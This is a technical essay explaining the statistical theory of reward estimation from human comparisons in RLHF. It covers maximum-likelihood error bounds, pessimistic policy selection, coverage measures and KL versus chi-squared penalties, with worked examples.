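# Pessimistic reward estimation in RLHF: the theory of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

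## How is a reward estimated from human comparisons, and how accurate is the estimate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another system that acts, towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. First, people compare answers that existing models gave to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each pair of prompt and answer, so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. Finally, they train a policy, here the language model itself, to produce answers that score well. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that its labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter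 GPT-3.

The fitted reward is only an estimate of what people want, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the estimate rates highly. In reward overoptimization, the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton observed this in 2022, and it is part of the motivation for *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). Statisticians had studied for decades how to recover scores from comparisons, but most of their theory treats the items as unrelated and aims at a ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao wanted to know how many comparisons it takes to learn a reward that can safely be used to choose a policy, and whether the usual estimate is good enough for that. This section covers only the estimate, for which the results are mostly reassuring.

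### The reward and the labeler

Zhu and colleagues treat each prompt as a state s and each answer as an action a. A prompt arrives from a fixed distribution, the policy answers once, and the episode ends. A feature vector φ(s, a), a list of d numbers, represents the prompt and answer together, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

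The features φ are known and fixed, so only the weights θ have to be learned. The true weights are θ⋆. Every feature vector has length at most L and every admissible weight vector has length at most B, so no reward exceeds LB in absolute value. In a language model, φ would be the output of the network with its last layer removed, and fitting the reward would mean fitting a new last layer. Fixing the features is a simplification, since InstructGPT's developers could also let them change during reward training.

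Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward would not change anyone's choices. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao therefore also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes the ambiguity when each answer has its own weight.

People are not perfectly consistent judges. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The theory therefore needs a model of noisy choice, and it uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference in reward:

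P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀)))

An answer with reward 3 beats an answer with reward 1 in 88% of comparisons, because 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins with probability 50%.

Now suppose there are n comparisons. For the i-th, let xᵢ be the feature vector of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Given weights θ, the probability of the choice the labeler made is σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The log-likelihood of the whole data set is the sum

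log σ(⟨θ, x₁⟩) + log σ(⟨θ, x₂⟩) + … + log σ(⟨θ, xₙ⟩)

and the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), written θ̂, is the weight vector of length at most B that makes this sum as large as possible. A statistician would recognise logistic regression on feature differences. InstructGPT's reward model minimises the same kind of loss, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

### How close the estimate comes

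Let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ be the error in the weights. The central accuracy result, Lemma 3.1 in Zhu and colleagues, is that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here C is a numerical constant, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and ¼ that depends on L and B. The matrix Σ is the data covariance, built from the feature differences:

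Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n

If we ignore λ, the left-hand side depends on ΔᵀΣΔ, which is the average of ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩² over the comparisons. Each ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩ is the error in the estimated reward gap between the two answers of pair i, so the lemma bounds the root-mean-square error in reward gaps over the pairs that labelers compared. That error shrinks like √(d/n). Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves it, and doubling the number of features requires about twice as many comparisons to keep the error the same.

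This guarantee is weak for features that rarely differ between the compared answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward has two features, one for the clarity of an answer and one for its use of citations. Out of 10,000 comparisons, 9,999 are between answers that differ only by one unit of clarity, and one is between answers that differ only by one unit of citation. The weight on clarity can be estimated very accurately, but the weight on citations depends on one noisy judgment and could easily be off by 1. That mistake adds only 1/10,000 to ΔᵀΣΔ, which contributes 0.01 to the error after taking the square root. With more comparisons of the first kind, the measured error goes to zero, but the weight on citations gets no more accurate. If nobody had compared answers that differ in citations, the mistake would add nothing to the measured error. A policy trained on the estimate can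 still change its use of citations, which is the source of the problem with the MLE.

When there is a single prompt and every answer has its own separate reward, a graph can show whether the data suffice. Each answer is a dot, and a line joins any two answers that a labeler has compared. If the graph is connected, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any answer to any other, the data give information about every difference in reward. If it falls into two pieces, no amount of data within the pieces can determine how the rewards in one relate to those in the other. Nihar Shah and colleagues analysed this case in 2015, and the lemma extends their bound to arbitrary features. Zhu and colleagues also cite a lower-bound argument like Shah's to explain why the rate is optimal.

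The λ term is there to cover directions without data. Adding λI to Σ makes the left-hand side of the bound sensitive to errors in every direction, but it also adds λB² to the right-hand side. In a direction that nobody compared, the resulting limit on the error is at best proportional to B, which already followed from the assumption that all weights have length at most B.

### Why the bound holds, and the constant γ

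The proof uses the curvature of the likelihood, the noise in its slope, and the fact that the MLE fits the data at least as well as the true parameter does.

Take as the loss the negative log-likelihood divided by n. Its matrix of second derivatives is the average of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ over the comparisons, where p is the probability that θ gives to the observed choice. A difference of two feature vectors has length at most 2L, so the reward gap lies between −2LB and 2LB, and p(1 − p) can never be smaller than

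γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB))

It follows that moving away from θ⋆ by Δ bends the loss upwards by at least an amount proportional to γ·ΔᵀΣΔ.

If labelers' choices came out in exact proportion to their probabilities, the loss would have zero slope at θ⋆. Real samples deviate from those proportions, so the slope there is generally not zero. Each comparison contributes its x times a random term that has mean zero and size at most 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the resulting slope with the inverse of Σ + λI, which lets them compare it with Δ. They use a standard concentration inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its squared size is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. The bound grows with d because noise can point along each of the d feature directions.

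Since θ̂ minimises the loss, the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ⋆. The upward bend therefore cannot exceed what the noisy slope gains. Writing ‖Δ‖ for the error on the left of the lemma, and ignoring λ, this reads

γ‖Δ‖² ≤ constant · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖Δ‖

Dividing both sides by γ‖Δ‖ leaves the bound.

The lemma's printed formula for γ contains LB, but its proof derives 2LB. The proof's version is the one to use. The paper's later results on rankings and on sequences of actions also have 2LB in the cases that should reduce to this lemma.

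γ shrinks exponentially as LB grows. It is about 0.105 at LB = 1, 0.018 at LB = 2, and 0.000045 at LB = 5. The number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with 1/γ², so raising LB from 1 to 2 multiplies it by about 35, and raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies it by more than five million. For comparisons of whole sequences of H actions, the exponent grows from 2LB to 2HLB, so γ shrinks even faster.

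When one answer is far better than another, labelers choose it almost every time. Gaps of 10 and 12 therefore produce nearly the same data, and the comparison carries hardly any information about the size of the gap. Still, γ is a worst-case value, calculated as if every pair had the largest gap that the assumptions allow, and a data set full of close calls has far more curvature. It is less clear how much the exponential matters in practice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one answer often does dominate another in language-model data, which makes guarantees of this type vacuous. The same paper gives an algorithm without the exponential dependence, which earlier researchers had conjectured was unavoidable. That algorithm chooses which comparisons to collect as it runs, whereas Zhu's lemma is about an existing data set, so the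 result does not carry over to it directly.

### Rankings of more than two answers

Asking a labeler to rank several answers at once is quicker than asking about each pair. For this the theory uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to rankings of K answers. The labeler picks a favourite from all K, then a favourite from the remaining K − 1, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(reward). If r₁ is the reward of the answer ranked first, r₂ of the second, and so on, then

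P(ranking) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)) × exp(r₂)/(exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_K)) × … × 1

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a labeler ranking three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0 picks the best answer first with probability 0.67 and then the middle one with probability 0.73, so the labeler returns the correct order 49% of the time. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) explains that the model rests on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. The results below depend on this substantive assumption about people.

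There are two ways to fit the reward to rankings. The full-ranking MLE maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole rankings. The other method splits each ranking of K answers into its K(K − 1)/2 implied pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to those. Ouyang and colleagues used the second method for InstructGPT. Their labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

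Splitting a ranking into pairs has some justification, because each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce model if the ranking follows Plackett–Luce. But the pairs are not independent. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has thereby put A above C, and the split likelihood counts this as a third piece of evidence. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), on learning rewards for robots from rankings by a vision-language model, describes splitting as losing the joint structure of the data, though the individual comparisons are kept.

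Because of this dependence, the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues also overfitted within a single pass over the data when they shuffled all the pairs into one data set. They avoided this by processing all pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the averaging keeps prompts with many answers from dominating the fit. The averaged loss still treats the pairs from a prompt as independent.

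Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights, in the same sense as before, with Σ now averaging over all pairs within each ranking. For the split version, the finite-sample bound has the same form as in the lemma. For the full-ranking MLE, the term (d + log(1/δ)) is multiplied by K⁴, and γ falls to exp(−4LB). Ignoring constants, at K = 9 and LB = 1 the guarantee for the full ranking is more than 400 times weaker than for the split version.

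The smaller bound for InstructGPT's pair-based shortcut does not show that it is more accurate, because these are upper limits on the error and Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the full ranking is loose. They still keep K small because, they argue, people cannot reliably rank many items; one recommendation they cite is no more than seven. The estimates' behaviour as n grows is a better guide. Both become normally distributed around θ⋆, and Zhu and colleagues use a classical result on estimating equations to conclude that the full-ranking MLE has the smaller variance. Han and Xu report compatible results for a different setting, where every item has its own score and the number of items grows. Both the full and the pair-based estimates are again consistent and asymptotically normal, and the choice between them trades statistical efficiency against computation.

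A small simulation by Zhu and colleagues agrees with the asymptotic theory. They drew features and true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 rankings, with K = 4 and K = 9. Both errors fell as the sample grew. The full-ranking MLE had the smaller error, and the gap was larger at K = 9, where splitting each ranking into pairs discards more of its structure. Because the simulation used three features and synthetic labelers, it checks the mathematics but gives little evidence of how much a developer of a large reward model would gain by switching to the full-ranking MLE.

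### Rewards that are not linear

Actual reward models are neural networks, and training changes more than their last layer. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues allow the reward to be any smooth function of θ whose values, first derivatives and second derivatives stay below constants α₀, α₁ and α₂. Σ is then built from differences in the gradient of the reward instead of differences in features, and γ has the same form with α₀ in place of LB. The bound (Theorem A.2) becomes

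√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)·B² )

If the reward is linear, α₂ is zero and the bound reduces to the lemma. If it is nonlinear, the terms containing α₂ do not shrink as n grows. One of them has γ in the denominator, so even a slightly nonlinear reward can keep the bound too large to be informative.

The floor arises because the loss may not be convex when the reward is nonlinear. The curvature argument then fails, and the proof has to subtract a worst-case bound on the effect of the second derivatives. This doesn't show that the estimate itself stops improving. Zhu and colleagues also show that with unlimited data the true weights minimise the loss, for nonlinear rewards and even for rankings split into pairs, although other weights might do equally well. They leave open how to get an error that vanishes with more data. The later paper *Learning Guarantee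 of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) develops a guarantee for rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons, stated explicitly in terms of the network's depth and width. It covers fully connected feed-forward networks, which are simpler than the transformers used as reward models for language.

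## Why can the maximum-likelihood reward produce a bad policy, and how does pessimism repair it?

As the citations example showed, the MLE can be badly wrong about a feature that labelers rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that such errors can harm the greedy policy, which always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. They measure a policy's sub-optimality, meaning the true expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy being evaluated. Theorem 3.9 describes a problem with four answers in which the greedy policy's expected sub-optimality is at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons n. On the same problem, the sub-optimality of a pessimistic method shrinks like 1/√n.

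### Four answers and one unlucky comparison

The example has a single prompt and four answers. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the theory allows weight vectors of length up to 2. Every answer's feature vector has a zero in the third place, so the third weight only makes the weights sum to zero.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after a misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
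| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Labelers compare answers 1 and 2 n − 1 times and answers 2 and 3 once. They never see answer 4, which is the best. Answers 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the estimate of the first weight, which separates the two bad answers from the two good ones, depends on the single comparison between answers 2 and 3. Answer 2's reward is 1 lower than answer 3's, so a labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce model prefers answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27.

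Suppose that happens. The likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, so the MLE increases that weight until the vector reaches its maximum length. If the second weight is estimated at its true value, the estimate is about (1.36, 0.1, −1.46). The greedy policy then picks answer 1 and loses 1.0 compared with answer 4. Further comparisons of answers 1 and 2 cannot correct this. Averaged over lucky and unlucky judgments, the loss is about 0.27, so the theorem's 0.1 is conservative.

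The theorem is stated for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500. This gap looks harmless, because any positive estimate of the first weight makes the greedy policy choose answer 1 or 2. Even at small n, a misleading comparison produces a positive estimate unless the other comparisons are extremely lopsided.

A more serious qualification is that the sampling plan in the four-answer example changes with n, so the example does not show that the MLE fails when developers collect more data of the same kind. The share of comparisons between answers 2 and 3 is 1/n, so there is exactly one such comparison however large the data set. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) states that with a finite list of answers and fixed sampling proportions, the MLE converges to the true rewards. (The plan must also link all the answers through comparisons, which the theorem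 leaves implicit.) If 1% of the comparisons were between answers 2 and 3, then 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 of them, and answer 2 would win a majority less than once in a million.

The 2024 paper uses a similar example with three answers. Zhu and colleagues defend the shrinking share as imitating a regime in which the number of samples is comparable to the number of dimensions and the data cover those dimensions unevenly. Even a large data set can then contain many features that only a handful of comparisons touch. That seems a fair picture of language, and having many such features makes a mistake more likely. If ten answers each had a reward 1 lower than a rival's and were each compared with it once, the chance that at least one of them would be preferred is about 96%, and one such mistake is enough to mislead a greedy policy.

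### Valuing each policy by its worst plausible reward

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name clinical trials and online education among the applications, since experiments there can harm people. An algorithm that can experiment will try an overrated action, see a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an algorithm limited to fixed records has no such chance to correct itself. In 2021 Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang, and separately a group led by Paria Rashidinejad that included Zhu and Jiao, analysed a pessimistic remedy, which values a policy at the low end of the range consistent with the data. Both groups studied records that contained the rewards themselves, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao adapt the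 idea to records of comparisons.

Their pessimistic MLE (Algorithm 1) starts from the ordinary estimate θ̂ and the data covariance Σ. It then forms a confidence set, which contains every admissible weight vector θ with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f

The width f equals the error bound for the MLE, so the true weights lie in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is narrow in directions that labelers compared often and wide in others. The method scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and returns the policy with the highest score.

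There is a formula for that lowest value. Let z be the average feature vector of the policy's answers over all prompts, minus a fixed reference vector v. Then

pessimistic value = ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − f · √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z)

The first part is the ordinary estimate, measured relative to v. The rest is a penalty, which is large when z points in a direction that the comparisons hardly measured. The formula ignores the limits on the length and sum of the weights, but enforcing them could only raise the lowest value. Because z is an average over prompts, uncertainty on one prompt can cancel uncertainty on another, but this also means that the method cannot choose the answer to each prompt separately.

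### The guarantee

Theorem 3.2 bounds the sub-optimality of the policy that the method returns. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π relative to v, V̂(π) for its pessimistic value, π⋆ for the best policy and π̂ for the one chosen. The sub-optimality is then

[V(π⋆) − V̂(π⋆)] + [V̂(π⋆) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value of all policies. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, the last bracket cannot be positive either, since V̂(π̂) is a minimum over a set that includes them. That leaves the amount by which the method undervalues the best policy. Moving from the true weights to θ̂ changes the value of π⋆ by at most one penalty, and moving from θ̂ to the worst weights in the set changes it by at most one more. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

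sub-optimality ≤ 2f · √(z⋆ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z⋆)

where z⋆ is the average feature vector of the best policy minus v.

The same three brackets show why the greedy policy can fail. If V̂ is the plain estimate, the last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen policy's value. Nothing keeps this term small, and the policy was chosen because its estimate was high. Pessimism removes the term and leaves only an error about π⋆. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π⋆, so the method does at least nearly as well as every policy whose value the data determine well, even if the best policy is not among them.

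### The method on the four answers

The figures below come from putting the example's values into Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's formula, because they do not work through the example numerically. The calculation uses λ = 0, the misleading estimate (1.36, 0.1, −1.46) and an illustrative width f = 3/√n. This width is large enough that the confidence set contains the true weights, which lie 2.36/√n from the estimate.

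| Answer | v = 0, n = 500 | v = 0, n = 10,000 | v = (1, 0, 0), n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.54 | −1.54 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −1.64 | −1.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −4.36 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −4.26 |

With v = 0, the method works as intended. The penalty on answers 1 and 2 is about 3 at any n, because only one comparison informs the first weight, however large n is. At n = 10,000, the penalty on answer 4 is 0.03, and the method picks it. At n = 500, that penalty is 0.13, which is more than answer 4's advantage, so the method picks answer 3 and loses 0.1.

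The theoretical width is far larger. With δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant C set to 1, it is roughly 700/√n here, mostly because of γ. The method would then keep choosing answer 3 until there were about 50 million comparisons. A steady loss of 0.1 is still better than the greedy policy's average loss of 0.27, but anyone applying the method would have to tune the width instead of taking it from the theorem.

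The penalty on an answer depends on the direction from v to the answer's features, so the choice of v matters a great deal. In this example, answers 1 and 2 appear in nearly every comparison and get the heaviest penalties, while answer 4 never appears and gets almost none. The paper's description of pessimism as discounting actions that are rare in the data therefore doesn't fit this example.

### The choice of reference vector

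Subtracting the same v from every feature vector leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect the greedy policy, but it does change the penalties. Zhu and colleagues introduce v because comparisons reveal only differences. In their example, two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but never about the first, which both answers share. With v = 0, the penalty on the answer (1, 1) grows without limit as λ goes to zero, even though the data determine how the two answers compare. With v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the uncertainty factor is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

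In the four-answer example, that rule gives the wrong result. Answer 2 takes part in every comparison, so the rule sets v = (1, 0, 0). The heavy penalty now falls on answers 3 and 4, and at n = 10,000 the method picks answer 1 and loses 1.0. At n = 500 it picks answer 2 and loses 1.1. Even if the single comparison is judged correctly, at n = 10,000 answers 3 and 4 have values of −1.54 and −1.44, still below answer 1's 0.07. The pessimistic method with this v makes the large mistake every time, compared with 27% of the time for the greedy policy.

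This is consistent with Theorem 3.2, which holds for every v. With v = (1, 0, 0), the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 6, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.1. With v = 0, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.06 at n = 10,000.

The data contain a lot of information about how the reward of answer 1 differs from that of answer 2, and hence about how answer 4 differs from answer 3, but almost none about which of these two pairs is better. A pessimistic method favours the pair that contains the reference, and the reference v = 0 happens to be the feature vector of answer 3. The success in Theorem 3.9 therefore depends on a good choice of reference as well as on pessimism. The data cannot show which reference is good, because the guarantee depends on the features of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance.

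Collecting better data can also fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that their bound can be used to choose which pairs to show labelers next, by finding those whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover worst. In the example, labelers would compare answers 2 and 3 again, and a few dozen more judgments would almost certainly expose the mistake.

### Coverage, and whether any method could do better

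The paper measures coverage by the square root in its guarantee, √(z⋆ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z⋆). When this is small, the comparisons give a good estimate of the best policy's value relative to v. Jiang and Xie explain that theory of this kind distinguishes data that cover all policies from data that cover a single good one. The greedy policy is safe if the comparisons measure every direction well, since no answer can then be badly overrated. Pessimism needs good coverage of only one good policy, which is a much weaker requirement for a data set that was not designed to provide coverage.

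In this sense, the data can cover the best answer even if it never appears in them. A simpler measure in offline reinforcement learning is the new policy's probability of taking an action divided by the old policy's. By that measure the data do not cover answer 4 at all, because the ratio is infinite. By Zhu's measure with v = 0, its coverage is about 1, close to ideal, because answer 4 differs from answer 3 exactly as answer 1 differs from answer 2. This is possible because the reward is assumed to be linear in known features. If the second feature were worth something different when the first is absent, we could learn nothing about answer 4 from comparisons of answers 1 and 2.

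Theorem 3.10 limits how much any method can improve on the guarantee. With more than six features and enough data, every method has a sub-optimality of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage measure (with v = 0 and λ = 0) is at most Λ. The proof builds a problem with d/3 prompts and three answers to each. On every prompt, one answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than its main rival. Labelers see that answer so seldom that the data don't reliably show which, so any method goes wrong on a fair share of the prompts.

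The lower bound matches Theorem 3.2 in its dependence on n, d and Λ, so Zhu and colleagues call the pessimistic MLE optimal up to constant factors. Those constants include 1/γ, which appears only in the upper bound and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The gap between the bounds is therefore much wider for large rewards than for small ones. The match also does not show that pessimism is the only way to reach the optimal rate.

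### Simulations

Zhu and colleagues also ran both methods on the four-answer example, with n between 10 and 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. The MLE's estimation error fell as n grew, but the greedy policy stayed bad. They report that the pessimistic policy's loss vanished. The paper doesn't give the width, λ or v, and the result depends on them. With v = 0 and a width of 3/√n, the method would typically still choose answer 3 at n = 500 and lose 0.1. It needs a width below about 2.2/√n to prefer answer 4 by then. The simulation therefore shows that pessimism can work on this example with a suitable width, but not that the theorem's width works at these sample sizes.

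An independent group, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), found the same pattern for the greedy policy. Their paper, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is mainly about how to choose which comparisons to collect and whom to ask, but it uses a small simulation to motivate a pessimistic policy. The simulation isn't an exact replication because its four answers have different features and weights. They sampled answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and deliberately left out answer 4, the best one. Over 100 runs, the estimation error fell with more data, while the greedy policy's sub-optimality stayed constant.

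The sampling plan of Liu and colleagues does not change with n, so their result answers part of the objection to the original example. It shows that a fixed plan can also make the MLE fail if it leaves a feature direction unmeasured. Comparisons among their first three answers vary in only two of the three feature directions, and those answers differ from answer 4 partly in the missing direction. More data of the same kind cannot show how that part of the difference affects the reward. Their pessimistic formula has no reference vector, which is equivalent to setting v = 0. This again favours the best answer, because its feature vector has a component in the unmeasured direction about 17 times smaller than the others have, and it therefore receives a smaller penalty.

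### Tasks with several steps

In tasks with several steps, each action affects which situation comes next, and the result depends on what labelers compare. If they compare whole trajectories from the same starting point by total reward, the pessimistic method still works. A trajectory's feature vector is the sum of its steps' feature vectors, and known transition probabilities let us compute how often any policy visits each situation. A policy's value is then still a weighted sum with the weights θ, and Theorem 5.2 gives the same kind of guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for data that their own procedure selects. The problem is harder if labelers compare single actions by the total reward that would follow under the best possible continuation. These comparisons give a confidence set for the value of acting optimally afterwards, while pessimism needs a lower limit on the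 value of each candidate policy, which may not act optimally. The greedy policy is enough when the data cover every direction well, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao left open how to build a provably pessimistic method for single-action comparisons when coverage is poor.

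## Does the usual KL penalty already supply the pessimism?

Finding the worst case over a confidence set is practical when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but much harder when it is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case, and suggest introducing pessimism while training the policy instead. As an example, they cite InstructGPT, whose developers added terms that keep the trained policy close to the original one. Zhu and colleagues write that their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for such terms. If so, developers who penalise departures from the original model already practise a form of pessimism.

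The usual term is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π₀, written KL(π‖π₀), is the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. Training then maximises

E[r̂(s, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π₀)

where r̂ is the estimated reward, the average is over the answers of π, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The solution is

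π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(η·r̂(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The penalised policy reweights the answers of the reference policy, and an answer that the reference never gives keeps probability zero at any η. Unlike the penalty in the pessimistic MLE, the KL penalty takes no account of how many comparisons there are or which features they measure.

### Staying close to the wrong answers

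The following calculation adds a KL penalty to the four-answer example of Zhu and colleagues, who do not apply one themselves. It assumes n = 500 and a reference policy that gives each answer as often as it appears in the comparisons, so the probabilities of answers 1 to 4 are 0.499, 0.5, 0.001 and 0. This policy puts nearly all its weight on the two worst answers, and its expected reward is 1.05 lower than that of answer 4.

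If the single comparison of answers 2 and 3 gives the wrong result, the penalised policy with η = 1 also loses 1.05. Weakening the penalty only moves the policy towards answer 1, which loses 1.0. If the comparison is correct, the greedy policy picks answer 4 and loses nothing, but the penalised policy with η = 1 still loses 1.04. Even with the true rewards, η would have to exceed about 7.3 for the penalised policy to give answer 3 half the time, and no value of η would make it give answer 4.

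Closeness to the data therefore differs from coverage in feature space. Answer 4 never appears in the data, but the comparisons cover it well relative to answer 3, and a KL penalty doesn't use that information. The penalty has the same flaw as the rule of thumb that sets the reference vector to the most common feature vector, since both treat the typical answer in the data as safe.

The result depends on the reference policy. A reference that always gave answer 3 would limit the loss to 0.1. In practice, developers have usually already trained the reference model to give reasonable answers, so staying close to it is a sensible precaution. But that precaution relies on the quality of the model, not on Zhu's theorem.

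### The case for a stronger penalty

Much of the later theory measures coverage by a ratio of probabilities, which is simpler than using features, and assumes that the reference policy generated the data. Under these assumptions, the data covers policies that are close to the reference, but it still matters how closeness is measured.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a measure. Like Zhu and colleagues, they judge a policy by its true reward, with no penalty in the goal. Let w = π/π₀ be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for an answer, and let e be the error in its estimated reward relative to other answers from the reference. The comparisons limit the average of e² over the reference's answers to some small number ε². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

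average of |e| under π = average of w·|e| under π₀ ≤ √(average of w² under π₀) · ε

Let C be the average of w² under π₀, which equals the χ²-divergence of π from π₀ up to a constant shift and scale. The estimate can overrate π by at most about √C·ε. If training subtracts a penalty of C/η, the remaining overrating is at most √C·ε − C/η, which never exceeds ηε²/4 however far π moves from π₀. This is why a χ² penalty works as pessimism. The penalty also lowers the score of the policy we want to find, in proportion to that policy's own C. Choosing η to balance the two effects leaves a loss of order √C·ε, where C is now computed only for the good policy.

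KL averages the log of the probability ratio w over the policy's answers, while C averages w itself. An answer that the new policy gives 1,000 times as often as the reference counts as 1,000 in the χ² average but only 6.9 in KL. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can have w as large as exp(ηR), while a χ² penalty limits it to about 1 + ηR. For R = 1 and η = 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

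Huang and colleagues propose χPO, a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO inverts the KL solution to compute an answer's reward from log w, while χPO uses w + log w. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward could then not be recovered from the policy. Using only comparisons, χPO achieves a loss that shrinks like √(C/n) against any policy that the reference covers. The bound still contains a factor exp(2R) from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and the best η depends on the C of the unknown good policy.

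Their example has one common answer, a₀, with reward ½. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time and an answer with reward 0 nearly all the rest of the time. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each. The learner knows that one has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. With n comparisons, the data contain neither rare answer about 14% of the time, and the MLE may then pick the wrong one as the best. If it does, and η is 2 log n or more, the KL-penalised policy gives the rare answer with reward 0 at least as often as a₀, and its loss compared with a₀ stays near ¼ or higher. χPO has a loss of order 1/√n.

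This example does not rule out every KL penalty, though. With η = log n, the paper's formula gives a loss of about 1/√n for the KL penalty too, or 0.01 at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues base their claim that no choice of η works on a more elaborate construction in an appendix.

A χ² penalty would not fix the policy in Zhu's four-answer example either. With a reference policy that imitates the data, C is 1,000 for answer 3 and infinite for answer 4, so the χPO guarantee gives no useful bound for matching either answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Zhu's feature-based coverage is a finer measure, but it applies only to linear models.

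### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood, put it into the KL solution and use the resulting policy, without a confidence set or extra penalty. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimate as it is. It differs from the greedy policy discussed earlier because it still gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can produce.

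The proof uses a limit on how far a KL-penalised policy π can move from the reference policy π₀. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(η·r) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does its average Z, so the ratio π/π₀ = exp(η·r)/Z lies between e^(−η) and e^η. This holds for every candidate reward, including incorrect ones.

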